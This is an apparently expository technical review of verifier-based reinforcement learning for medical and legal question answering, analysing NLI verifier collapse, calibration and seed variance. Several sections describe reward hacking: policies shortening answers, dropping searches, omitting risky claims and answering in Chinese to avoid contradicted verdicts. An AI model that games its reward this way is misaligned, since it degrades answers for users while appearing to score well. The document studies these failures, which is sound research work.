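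Chance is one possible explanation. Each configuration was trained with a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and another seed can produce a different policy. For a rough comparison, *Search-E1* (2026) reports results over three seeds for a search agent trained with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent's average rate of exactly correct answers was 0.426, with a standard deviation of 0.007. If BERTScore in the medical system varied as little as that, a difference of 0.029 between two runs would be about three standard deviations, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

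Other systems vary far more between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with an accuracy reward and a faithfulness reward, using three seeds for each, and measured how far the policies' behaviour depended on their reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The variation between runs was greater than the difference between the two rewards, so with a single run of each, either reward could have scored higher.

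Formatting failures can add to the variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two seeds of the same fine-tuning recipe scored 76.2 and 68.7. The lower-scoring model failed to write the requested answer line 41% of the time, and the other 10%. These models were fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, but a similar failure could have lowered the α = 0 score. Ji and colleagues do not report how often the α = 0 policy used valid answer tags.

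The two medical policies may also have seen different text during training. Verdicts from the check tool can influence what a policy writes next, even if they earn no reward. Meditron's verdicts would almost always have been neutral. If the α = 0 policy's verdicts came from the classifier, it probably saw a mixture, but Ji and colleagues do not name its verifier. A policy that drops a claim after an unfavourable verdict might move away from the physicians' answer, which would lower its BERTScore. This is speculation, and testing it would require a run with the verdicts hidden from the policy.

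Verdicts can also matter through the triage controller, without affecting the reward. The controller allows one search, one check and three turns for an easy question, and four searches, three checks and seven turns for a hard one. It raises a question's budget when the verifier's support rate falls below 40%, so Meditron's verdicts should have triggered an increase after almost every check. But the policy does not seem to have used the extra searches. With triage on, it made 0.30 searches per question, the same as the figure listed for the classifier policy.

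Training length may also have differed. One Meditron checkpoint with triage comes from step 93, but Ji and colleagues give no step count for the α = 0 run. It is also unclear whether the α = 0 run used triage. The table that reports this run lists the same scores for the classifier policy as the main results, where triage appears to have been off. If triage was also off for the α = 0 run, it should be compared with the Meditron policy's 0.599, which reduces the difference to 0.023.

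### What this means for the smaller comparisons

Ji and colleagues use the α = 0 run to separate the benefit of seeing verdicts from the benefit of being rewarded for them. BERTScore rises from 0.576 with α = 0 to 0.600 when the classifier's verdicts count towards the reward. But the Meditron run, whose verdicts contributed almost nothing to the reward, scored 0.599 without triage and 0.605 with it. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that rewarding the classifier's verdicts improved answer quality.

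The difference between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini is smaller, 0.600 against 0.591. Ji and colleagues concede that this is within plausible evaluation noise, the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of questions, but they still treat the order of the two as robust. More test questions would reduce this noise, but they would not show whether another training run with the same verifier would give the same order.

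The averaging method also affects differences of this size. The classifier policy beats the Meditron policy by 0.001 when each test set has equal weight, and by 0.007 when each question has equal weight (about 0.617 versus 0.610).

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a standard calculation for how many seeds a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, each configuration needs 16 seeds to establish a difference of 0.05 and about 99 to establish a difference of 0.02. Even with the standard deviation of 0.007 from *Search-E1*, establishing the difference of 0.009 between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini would take about 10 seeds for each. A medical run takes about two hours on two GPUs, so the 20 runs would take roughly 40 hours.

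## Why the medical verifier said neutral, and what each repair did

Ji and colleagues give three causes for Meditron's neutral verdicts. Meditron received too little of the evidence, it labelled whole sentences instead of single claims, and log-probability scoring favoured the neutral label. They fixed these problems one after another and recorded the support rate after each repair. The last two rows of the table show the hybrid and the classifier, the other verifiers they used in training.

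| Verifier | Evidence limit | Source of claims | Source of verdicts | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 256 tokens | Sentence splitting | Meditron | 0% |
| Longer evidence | 768 tokens | Sentence splitting | Meditron | 35.7% |
| Longer evidence, GPT claims | 768 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron | 37.5% |
| Longer evidence, GPT claims and verdicts | 768 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 65.6–77.5% |
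| Hybrid | 768 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron | 75.8% |
| Classifier | 768 tokens | Sentence splitting | PubMedBERT | 54.0% |

The first four rates appear to come from each verifier's own verdicts. The rates for the hybrid and the classifier may come from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts instead. None of the rates measures accuracy, since a verifier that labelled every claim entailed would reach 100%.

### Evidence cut to 256 tokens

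The search tool returns five passages of up to 256 tokens each. According to the paper's appendix, the program joins them in order of rank and cuts off whatever exceeds the token limit. A 256-token limit therefore keeps roughly the first passage, and a 768-token limit keeps the first three.

Suppose a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the policy answers that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect. If the passage confirming this ranks third, the shorter limit cuts it off and Meditron should answer neutral.

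Ji and colleagues write that the shorter limit of 256 tokens left only one or two sentences of the retrieved passages. That would make sense if the program divides the tokens equally among the five passages, about 51 each, but not if it joins the passages in order. If it does join them in order, ranking the passages better could help as much as raising the limit.

The longer limit raised the support rate from 0% to 35.7% without any change to Meditron's scoring. This counts against the paper's main claim, that collapse is specific to log-probability scoring, because the collapse stopped under the same scoring once Meditron had more text. The 35.7% is doubtful, since one of the collapsed checkpoints already had the longer limit.

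Longer evidence can also cause errors. NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, and in *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested such models on comparing a summary with a whole news article. A model trained on MNLI, a large general NLI dataset, detected inconsistent summaries with a balanced accuracy of 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they split the article into two-sentence blocks and the summary into sentences, and kept each summary sentence's highest entailment score. A model also trained on a second dataset, VitaminC, reached 72.1% on whole articles, so the problem with length depends heavily on the training data.

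In their worked example, the error is the opposite of Meditron's. The last of three summary sentences had no support in the article, but the model gave the whole summary a 0.91 probability of being entailed. When the sentences were scored separately, their highest entailment probabilities were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposed the unsupported one. Some of the claims behind Meditron's 35.7% could also be false entailments that appeared when the text got longer, and only human labels could rule this out.

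Scoring each of the five passages separately would let a medical verifier use them all without processing one long text, but it would miss claims that follow only from two passages taken together.

### Sentences that contain several claims

The policy might write, "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and paracetamol is a safer painkiller for people who take it." If the evidence confirms the first half but contains nothing about paracetamol, the correct verdict is neutral and φ is 0, because evidence entails a sentence only if it entails every part. If GPT-4o-mini splits the sentence into two claims, one is entailed and the other is neutral, and φ rises to 0.5 at full confidence.

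Laban and colleagues found a similar effect when they checked whole summaries against single sentences from the article. The MNLI model's accuracy was only 58.7%, because one sentence of an article rarely supports everything in a summary. Accuracy was 70.3% when they also split the summary into sentences.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence. If the evidence supports each piece with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, a perfect verifier would find support for 80% of single pieces but only about 37% of whole sentences (0.8^4.4).

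Scoring whole sentences therefore cannot alone explain a support rate of 0%. Given the calculation, the second repair also added surprisingly little, only 1.8 percentage points. Perhaps the policy's sentences contained fewer pieces than ChatGPT's, or perhaps Meditron still labelled supported pieces neutral after GPT-4o-mini had separated them. Ji and colleagues call the causes independent, but they added each repair on top of the previous ones, so the 1.8 points measure the effect of splitting only with Meditron as the scorer. Splitting could add much more with a better scorer.

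### A bias towards the neutral label

In log-probability scoring, the verdict is the label that the language model gives the highest probability as the next text. These probabilities depend on the claim, but also on how common the label's words are and how the prompt is worded.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured such biases in GPT-3. When GPT-3 sorted articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It generally chose topics more often if their names were common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). The examples in the prompt also biased its answers. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

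Zhao and colleagues measured a prompt's bias by replacing the input with "N/A". GPT-3 should have assigned positive and negative equal probabilities, but with one prompt it gave positive 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". The invented numbers below show how this could change an NLI verdict.

| Label | Probability for the claim | Probability for "N/A" | Ratio | Ratio rescaled to sum to 1 |
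|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 0.38 | 0.15 | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Contradicted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Before the correction the verdict is neutral, and afterwards it is entailed.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on CommitmentBank, an entailment dataset with the labels "True", "False" and "Neither". Without examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 48.2% for the largest GPT-3 model but fell from 44.6% to 17.9% for the older GPT-2. The method assumes that every label should be equally probable for "N/A". That makes sense for film reviews, but a claim that reads "N/A" is neutral towards any evidence, so the correction could push a verifier too far away from neutral.

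The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later methods. One replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. According to the survey, both the "N/A" and random-word versions can misjudge the bias when the input has several sentences, as evidence and a claim usually do. Another method, Batch Calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs.

Meditron may plausibly have a bias of this kind, but Ji and colleagues infer it from what was left after the first two repairs and do not measure it directly. Their last repair does not isolate the bias either, because it replaced Meditron with GPT-4o-mini, changed the scoring method, and added a prompt that penalises neutral verdicts. Any of these changes could have raised the support rate from 37.5% to 65.6–77.5%.

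A model's probabilities can also be useful when its labels are biased. In *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026), language models read hospital records and predicted which patients would die within a year. Given full records, Llama-3.1-70B rated patients who died as more at risk than patients who survived in about 80% of comparisons, but only 42% of its yes-or-no predictions were right. About 41% of the patients died, so predicting death for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Li and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to poor calibration. Meditron may similarly give supported claims a higher probability of entailment than unsupported ones, even when it labels both neutral. If so, a reward based on that probability could distinguish them.

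### Two results for the hybrid verifier

The hybrid verifier uses the same combination as the third row of the repair chain, so its support rate should be close to 37.5%, but Ji and colleagues report 75.8%.

The paper gives two incompatible explanations for the higher figure. The first, in a note to the table of verifiers, is that GPT-4o-mini's claims reduce the effect of the log-probability bias. This does not fit the repair chain, in which those claims added only 1.8 points. The second, in the main text, is "swapping the scorer", which cannot be right because the hybrid still uses Meditron's log-probability scoring.

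The gap could come from different judges, if the 37.5% is based on Meditron's verdicts and the 75.8% on GPT-4o-mini's. The two figures may also describe different answers, because the 75.8% comes from a policy trained with the hybrid and the 37.5% may not.

If Meditron produced the 75.8%, better claim extraction nearly eliminated the collapse, and a developer could keep a cheap local model for the verdicts. If GPT-4o-mini produced it, the figure does not show whether the hybrid's own verdicts varied during training. The policy trained with the hybrid had a BERTScore of 0.565, the lowest of the four.

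### A classifier trained on labelled pairs

The classifier is PubMedBERT, a 110-million-parameter language model trained on biomedical articles. Ji and colleagues added a classification head, an output layer that gives a probability for each of the three verdicts, and trained the whole model on 11,232 pairs from Romanov and Shivade's clinical dataset. It labelled 84.1% of the 1,422 test pairs correctly. Its F1 scores were 0.85 for entailed, 0.81 for neutral and 0.86 for contradicted pairs, so unlike the fine-tuned Meditron, it was not obviously weak on any label.

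The policy trained with this classifier had a support rate of 54.0%, ranging from 29.5% on the Medical set to 73.2% on MedQuAD. If the classifier was the judge, it avoided collapse despite two of the conditions Ji and colleagues blame. It also labels whole sentences, and in training its input was at most 256 tokens for evidence and claim together. PubMedBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it could not have read 768 tokens of evidence at once. This is the best argument for their view that the scoring method mattered most.

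The comparison still does not isolate the classification head. If each label is a single token, both methods multiply the model's internal representation of the text by one set of weights per label and turn the results into probabilities. A classification head learns those weights from labelled pairs, while a language model learns them from predicting ordinary text. The lack of training on labelled pairs may therefore explain the collapse better than the scoring method does.

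Two other systems provide similar evidence. *MedRAGChecker* combines three fine-tuned language models, including Meditron, into one verifier. It labelled 52.7% to 67.3% of the claims in three medical models' answers as entailed, although this does not show how Meditron would have done alone. *EVIGEN* uses a fine-tuned Llama model that scores its verdicts as tokens, but it reserves special tokens for them, which removes the bias towards common words. It then applies Platt calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match how often it is right. Training Meditron on the same pairs as PubMedBERT while keeping log-probability scoring would be a fairer test of the scoring method.

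Ji and colleagues call their classifier "calibrated", but they mean only that its verdicts do not collapse. In the usual sense, a calibrated verifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. That kind of calibration matters here because φ multiplies each verdict by its confidence. The classifier was also trained on single-sentence premises but used to judge joined passages. The same mismatch caused errors in *SummaC*, so the classifier's accuracy on the policy's claims may be well below 84.1%.

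Biomedical training does not seem essential for avoiding collapse. A DeBERTa model with a classification head trained on general NLI data gave a support rate of 45.6% and a BERTScore of 0.591.

### What happened when GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward

GPT-4o-mini ended the constant neutral verdicts, but the policy then learned to earn reward in ways that made its answers worse, which is known as reward hacking. Ji and colleagues added a countermeasure for each shortcut, which they say led to the next shortcut.

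| Training setup | Shortcut | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini verdicts | Answers fell from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty for missing tags or fewer than 50 characters |
| Format penalty added | No search for 98% of questions | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
| Search bonus added | Answers fell to 141 characters | Triage, which limits searches, checks and turns |
| Triage added | 64.4% of answers in Chinese | Instruction to respond in English |

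Short answers can score well because φ is an average over claims. One reply to the psoriasis question read, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." GPT-4o-mini found one claim in it and labelled it entailed, so φ was 1 at full confidence. A fuller answer with four entailed claims and one contradicted claim would have φ = (4 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5. Leaving out the claims most likely to be contradicted would raise the average, though cutting claims at random would not. The base reward does little to prevent this selective omission, because its length score stops rising at 80 characters.

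The format penalty brought the average length back up to 216 characters. The penalty applied only to answers shorter than 50 characters, and the average was already 130, so it is unclear why it worked so well. The starting figure of 394 is also uncertain, because it is the length of the single Meditron answer that Ji and colleagues print as an example.

It is harder to explain why the policy stopped searching. Without evidence, the correct verdict on almost any claim is neutral, which earns no reward, so a policy should lose reward when it stops searching. Skipping searches could still increase reward if GPT-4o-mini used its own knowledge to label claims as entailed, and a prompt that penalises neutral verdicts would make this more likely. The verifier term would then reward claims that matched what GPT-4o-mini had learned in training, whether or not the policy had found evidence for them.

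With the search bonus, the policy searched on 96.6% of questions. But triage seems to have undone most of this gain. The final version, which included every countermeasure, made only 0.31 searches per question.

Ji and colleagues suggest that Chinese answers earned a similar word-overlap reward while avoiding contradictions, because the verifier's prompt was in English. The similar overlap reward is hard to believe, since a Chinese answer shares hardly any words with an English reference. An English answer with an F1 of 0.2 and the full length score has a base reward of about 0.22, while a Chinese answer with no overlap has about 0.17. If the Chinese answer gets only neutral verdicts, it earns more than the English one only when the English answer's φ is below about −0.23. Switching to Chinese would therefore raise the reward when it avoids enough contradictions, but not when it replaces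 well-supported English. It could raise the reward more generally if GPT-4o-mini labelled Chinese claims entailed more readily.

Adding an instruction to respond in English and retraining from scratch removed the Chinese answers. The resulting policy had a BERTScore of 0.601 and put every answer in valid tags.

A plot in the appendix casts doubt on the idea that each countermeasure exposed the next shortcut, because all the shortcuts appear in a single run with GPT-4o-mini and no countermeasures. The verifier reward levels off at about step 50, answers shorten at about step 60, searches drop at about step 110 and non-English text appears at about step 140. None of the shortcuts appear in the classifier's run in the same plot, which is better evidence for the classifier than the small difference in BERTScore.

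### Whether a moderate signal beats a strong one

Ji and colleagues call a verifier's signal moderate if the support rate is up to about 60% and strong if it is above 75%. They argue that a moderate signal trains better answers because a strong one leads to reward hacking. Their main evidence is that the classifier policy had a BERTScore of 0.600, compared with 0.591 for the GPT-4o-mini policy. Each policy had only one run, so chance could explain the gap.

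Reward hacking may not explain this gap. The GPT-4o-mini policy in the main results made 0.94 searches per question, so it was not the policy that had stopped searching, though it may still have written short answers. With all the countermeasures, the GPT-4o-mini policy's score of 0.601 matches the classifier's.

Ji and colleagues also varied α, the weight on the verifier term. They predicted that GPT-4o-mini's policy would get steadily worse as α rose and that the classifier's would stay about the same.

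| α | BERTScore, classifier | BERTScore, GPT-4o-mini | Support rate, classifier | Support rate, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 | 46.4% | 74.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.545 | 0.584 | 32.1% | 88.6% |

Neither prediction held. GPT-4o-mini's policy did worst at the lowest weight, and the classifier's score changed by up to 0.069. The classifier scored higher than GPT-4o-mini only at α = 1, the setting used for the main results. On word overlap, it led at α = 0.5 and 1 but not at 2.

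The classifier's BERTScores also look erratic. They were 0.576 at α = 0, 0.531 at α = 0.5, 0.600 at α = 1 and 0.545 at α = 2. It is hard to see why α = 0.5 should score lower than both α = 0 and α = 1, unless separate runs differ by several hundredths for other reasons. One possible cause of the low score at α = 2 is that the multiplier 1 + 2φ becomes negative when φ falls below −0.5, so a better match with the reference answer lowers the reward.

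The results for the other two policies are mixed evidence for the argument. The table shows BERTScores, with the reported support rates in brackets for the two verifiers being compared.

| Policy | Meditron | Classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.600 (54.0%) | 0.591 (86.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.597 | 0.521 (49.4%) | 0.437 (0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.594 | 0.591 (85.3%) | 0.582 (87.2%) |

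The classifier beats GPT-4o-mini on all three policies. Ji and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-7B policies on MIRAGE, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, where the classifier's policy answered 58.3% correctly and GPT-4o-mini's 52.1%. The classifier may well be a better source of reward than GPT-4o-mini. But Meditron's policies score about as well as the classifier's on both Qwen models and much better on Llama, so BERTScore gives little reason to prefer a working verifier to a collapsed one.

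The classifier's advantage also doesn't depend on a moderate support rate. On Qwen3-4B, its support rate was 85.3%, well into the strong range, yet all or nearly all answers had valid tags and word overlap was as good as on Qwen2.5-7B. Ji and colleagues conclude that the strength of a signal depends on the policy as well as the verifier, and suggest that a smaller policy can reach fewer shortcuts. They describe the classifier as judging "the same claim–evidence pairs" in both cases, but two policies write different answers and may run different searches, so the higher rate could mean that Qwen3-4B made claims that were easier to support.

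The support rate is also a poor measure of how strongly a verifier can influence training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose the verifier labels each claim either entailed or neutral with full confidence, and p is the share it labels entailed. The variance of a claim's score is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a support rate of 54.0% and 0.12 at 86.1%. By this measure, the "moderate" classifier gives the stronger signal, and a verifier with a support rate of 100% gives none.

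## Rewarding the probability of entailment instead of the label

Two claims labeled neutral can have very different probabilities of entailment. Suppose a verifier gives one claim 0.38 for entailed, 0.60 for neutral and 0.02 for contradicted, and gives another 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. A reward based on the label would be zero for both claims, but a reward based on the entailment probability would be 0.38 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Two systems have trained policies with rewards based on probabilities like these, although neither started with a verifier that labeled nearly all claims neutral.

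### An entailment reward for summaries

Roit and colleagues trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. Their verifier was an 11-billion-parameter T5 language model fine-tuned on an NLI dataset. It takes the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and outputs "1" for entailment or "0" for anything else. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "1":

r = log P(entailed)

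The training program gives this reward at the end of the summary and adds a penalty for moving away from the original summarisation model.

A summary that adds an unmentioned detail and one that contradicts the article both count as "0", so neutral has no label of its own and the designer doesn't have to choose a score for it. The summarization model would still learn nothing from the reward if the probability of "1" were the same for every summary.

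Like Meditron, this verifier scores its verdict as a token, so log-probability scoring can provide a useful reward, at least when the model has learned the labels from examples.

The logarithm also makes the reward most sensitive to differences between low entailment probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.08 adds 2.08 to the reward, while raising it from 0.92 to 0.99 adds only 0.07. A verifier biased against entailment would give most summaries low probabilities, so the reward would be most sensitive where most summaries fall. However, the logarithm amplifies meaningless differences between low probabilities as much as meaningful ones.

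After reinforcement learning, the share of the largest model's summaries that the verifier labelled entailed rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters were much stricter. Three people rated each of 100 summaries, and the share of ratings that found the summary fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. The raters also found the new summaries more concise and better at covering the main points.

Roit and colleagues also used the same verifier's labels to remove unsupported examples from the training data, then trained a model on the rest without reinforcement learning. Its summaries reached 74.5% by the verifier's labels and 31.3% by the human ratings. The comparison favours the entailment reward, but the two approaches differ in training method as well as in the form of the signal, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using probabilities.

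Part of the improvement came from omitting details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, mostly from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, omitted much more, and its summaries were half as long as the reference summaries.

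The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% also shows how much the verifier missed. By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported, and 28 of these added a small detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called a man an ambassador although the article never mentioned his job. The verifier had labelled most of these summaries entailed, possibly because it relied on information from its training instead of the article.

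Roit and colleagues warn that their policies cannot learn to avoid errors that the NLI model does not detect. Rewarding the probability of entailment instead of the label does not remove this limit. If the verifier assigns 0.95 to both an accurate summary and one with an invented job title, both receive the same reward.

### Scoring one part of a record at a time

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to diagnose heart disease from hospital records. For each patient, the policy lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. The verifier is a PubMedBERT model fine-tuned on general NLI data and on Romanov and Shivade's clinical pairs, so it closely resembles the classifier in the medical system.

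The program calculates the reward in five steps:

1. It joins the patient's main complaint and recent history to one other section of the record, such as the imaging report. It does this for every section and for any retrieved passages.
2. The verifier compares the reasoning with each of these premises, and the program computes P(entailed) − P(contradicted), which lies between −1 and +1.
3. The program keeps the score furthest from zero, with its sign.
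4. It averages these scores over the top three diagnoses to get the grounding score, g.
5. It adds up the parts of the reward:

R = format + correctness + 2 × (g + 1)/2

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness score is the share of the top three diagnoses that match the patient's recorded ones.

The formula omits the neutral probability, but a high one leaves less probability for the other two labels, which pulls the score towards zero. The claim with probabilities of 0.38 for entailed, 0.60 for neutral and 0.02 for contradicted scores 0.36. A claim with 0.4 for entailed and 0.4 for contradicted scores zero, the same as a claim with a neutral probability of 1.

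Step 3 keeps the largest score because most of a record is irrelevant to any one diagnosis. If an electrocardiogram supports the reasoning and four other sections are irrelevant to it, the five scores might be 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The largest is 0.9 and the mean is 0.18. Reasoning with no support scores 0 under either rule, so using the largest score instead of the mean makes the gap between supported and unsupported reasoning five times as wide. The program can therefore use a verifier that is correctly neutral about most of the evidence.

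The rule also lets one section decide the result. Scores of 0.6 and −0.7 give −0.7, so the supporting section has no effect, and a single confident mistake can override every other section in the same way. If the verifier had an independent 5% chance of such a mistake on each of eight sections, it would make at least one on about 34% of paragraphs. The real errors are probably not independent, because every premise repeats the same complaint and history.

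Tamo and colleagues describe a weight of 2 for grounding and 1 for correctness, but they rescale the grounding score g to (g + 1)/2. Doubling this gives g + 1, so a rise of 0.1 in g adds as much reward as a rise of 0.1 in correctness. Grounding can still change the reward more overall, because g ranges from −1 to +1 and correctness from 0 to 1.

They also trained policies on multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, with a general-purpose NLI model as the verifier. For these questions, the program scores each sentence of the reasoning against one legal passage known to support the right answer, then averages the scores. Because it compares each sentence with only one passage, the legal results do not test the rule of keeping the largest score.

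### What the grounding term added

Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached the highest grounding score. Its score rose from 47.6 to 78.2 according to the abstract, or 78.7 according to the results table, on a scale where 100 means full support. Its F1 score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Llama-3.1-8B's grounding score rose more, from 21.3 to 61.1, but started much lower.

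On the legal questions, Tamo and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of correct answers with a grounding score above 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 32.8% to 67.6% after training. They report a test set of 173 questions, but the published percentages fit 117. If the set had 117 questions, the model's reasoning was grounded in 22 of 67 correct answers before training and 48 of 71 afterwards. Accuracy hardly changed.

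Tamo and colleagues also trained three of the medical policies without the grounding term. Grounding in this table is the average score over all sections of the record, not the largest.

| Policy | Measure | Untrained | Correctness and format only | With grounding term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | F1 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grounding | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | F1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
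| Gemma-3-4B | Grounding | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | F1 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grounding | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

The grounding term accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in Llama's grounding score. All three policies scored three to five points higher on F1 when trained without the term, so it does not explain the better diagnoses. The abstract's claim that grounding improves "without sacrificing task accuracy" is true relative to the untrained models, but not relative to the policies trained without the term.

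This is better evidence for a faithfulness reward than anything in the medical study by Ji and colleagues, because the same verifier measured grounding with and without the reward, and grounding changed in the same direction for three policies. However, Tamo and colleagues did not train a policy on the verifier's labels or on the mean score over sections, so the experiment shows that the grounding term worked as a whole but not how much the probabilities contributed.

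The verifier that supplied the reward also produced these grounding scores, so the policies may have learned to write answers that only this verifier scores highly. Tamo and colleagues checked this by scoring the answers of five trained policies with a different NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-large. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose by 1.0 to 16.0 percentage points by DeBERTa's scores, compared with 5.3 to 29.8 points by the original verifier's. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the gains look smaller because DeBERTa was not trained on biomedical text. Some of the difference could also be reward hacking, and separating the two explanations would take human labels.

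### Two answers that are both labelled neutral

Suppose the verifier labels two answers neutral, but answer A has a grounding score of 0.08 and answer B has 0.01. Both have the right format. The table gives their GRPO advantages in a group of two.

| Correct diagnoses | Advantages if neutral scores zero | Advantages with grounding scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same number in A and B | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +1, B: −1 |
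| One more in A | A: +1, B: −1 | A: +1, B: −1 |
| One more in B | A: −1, B: +1 | A: −1, B: +1 |

When one of two answers has an extra correct diagnosis, its reward rises by 0.33, and the grounding gap of 0.07 makes no difference to the advantages. In a larger group, the gap has a small effect. For example, in a group of four, A and B each have two correct diagnoses and C and D have one, while A and C score 0.08 for grounding and B and D score 0.01. The advantages are +1.18 for A, +0.77 for B, −0.77 for C and −1.18 for D, so they depend mostly on correctness.

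When all the answers in a group score equally on correctness, the same gap of 0.07 produces a full-sized update. Such ties may be common on the legal questions, where each answer is either right or wrong. A policy that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would get all eight answers right in about 43% of groups of eight, and the update would then depend entirely on grounding unless the format also differed.

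The update is just as large if A scores higher only because of its phrasing, and training then reinforces that phrasing. Random errors would partly cancel over thousands of questions, but the effect of a consistent bias, such as one toward vague claims, would build up.

One case from Tamo and colleagues suggests that the noise can be large. The patient had a badly narrowed coronary artery, an abnormal stress test and a raised level of troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle. One model's reasoning cited all three findings and scored +0.93. Another's cited the stress test and the troponin and scored −0.35, although both findings are in the record. These are excerpts, so the omitted text may explain some of the difference. But a gap of 0.07 means little if the verifier can score two accurate readings of the same record so differently.

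Graded scores can therefore make a verifier useful if it labels every claim neutral but its probabilities still rank claims correctly. If the probabilities are unrelated to the evidence, graded scores do not help and may do harm, because they replace a reward of zero with noise. It is still unknown which case applies to Meditron.

### Replacing the NLI model

VERITAS, the training method in *Beyond Correctness*, keeps yes-or-no labels but changes the judge. The paper found that an NLI model often returned "no entailment" for a search agent's final reasoning and answer even when the two were consistent, particularly when the answer was short. The model was a T5 verifier closely related to the one Roit and colleagues used.

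A likely reason is that NLI models are designed for hypotheses that are full statements. If the reasoning concludes that a treaty dates from 1783 and the answer is just "1783", the answer makes no claim for the reasoning to entail. On one set of general questions, an agent's final reasoning contained its answer word for word in 80.8% of cases, but the NLI model labelled only 58.3% entailed. On questions that require combining several facts, the figures were 77.4% and 46.1%.

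The developers therefore reward reasoning that matches the answer, which they check by searching the reasoning for the answer's text. This avoids the false "no entailment" verdicts, but if the answer is 1783, reasoning that says the year was not 1783 would also pass.

To judge whether the reasoning uses the retrieved passages, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label examples and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 24,000 of them. The smaller model agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 cases, compared with 85 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, its task is easier than judging entailment. It is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information", so reasoning that discusses a passage but misreads it could still earn the reward.

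The developers distrust NLI, but they don't reject it for all retrieval systems. They still use the NLI model, alongside a language-model judge, to measure whether search queries follow from the agent's reasoning. The problem with short answers should matter less in *EvidenceRL*, where the hypothesis is a sentence or a whole paragraph.

With the reward for using retrieved passages, the agent's average rate of exactly correct answers rose from 0.431 to 0.447 over seven question sets. Three repeat runs gave 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the gain.

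The new judge did not prevent reward hacking. The successful version adds the faithfulness reward only later in training. When the developers added it from the start, the automatic faithfulness score was 0.766 instead of 0.697, but the rate of correct answers fell to 0.433. They also found that weighting the faithfulness rewards above 0.05, against 1 for a correct answer, made the agent worse.

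## Penalising contradiction more than lack of support

A designer can keep the three labels but change the reward for each. With an asymmetric penalty, a contradicted claim lowers the reward by more than an entailed claim raises it. Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril asks about painkillers. An unverified remark about paracetamol may do no harm, but the patient could get hurt if the answer says ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril and the evidence contradicts this.

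Ji and colleagues score a contradicted claim −1.5 because they consider it worse than an unverified one in medicine. That reason supports a negative score but not −1.5 in particular, since −1 would also rank contradicted claims below neutral ones. To justify −1.5, a designer has to judge that one contradicted claim does more harm than one supported claim does good. They don't explain how they chose the number, and although they varied α, which scales all three scores together, they didn't vary the weight on contradiction alone.

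### When a claim is worth making

Let λ be the cost of a contradicted claim, with entailed claims earning 1 and neutral claims 0. At full confidence, a claim's expected score is

P(entailed) − λ × P(contradicted)

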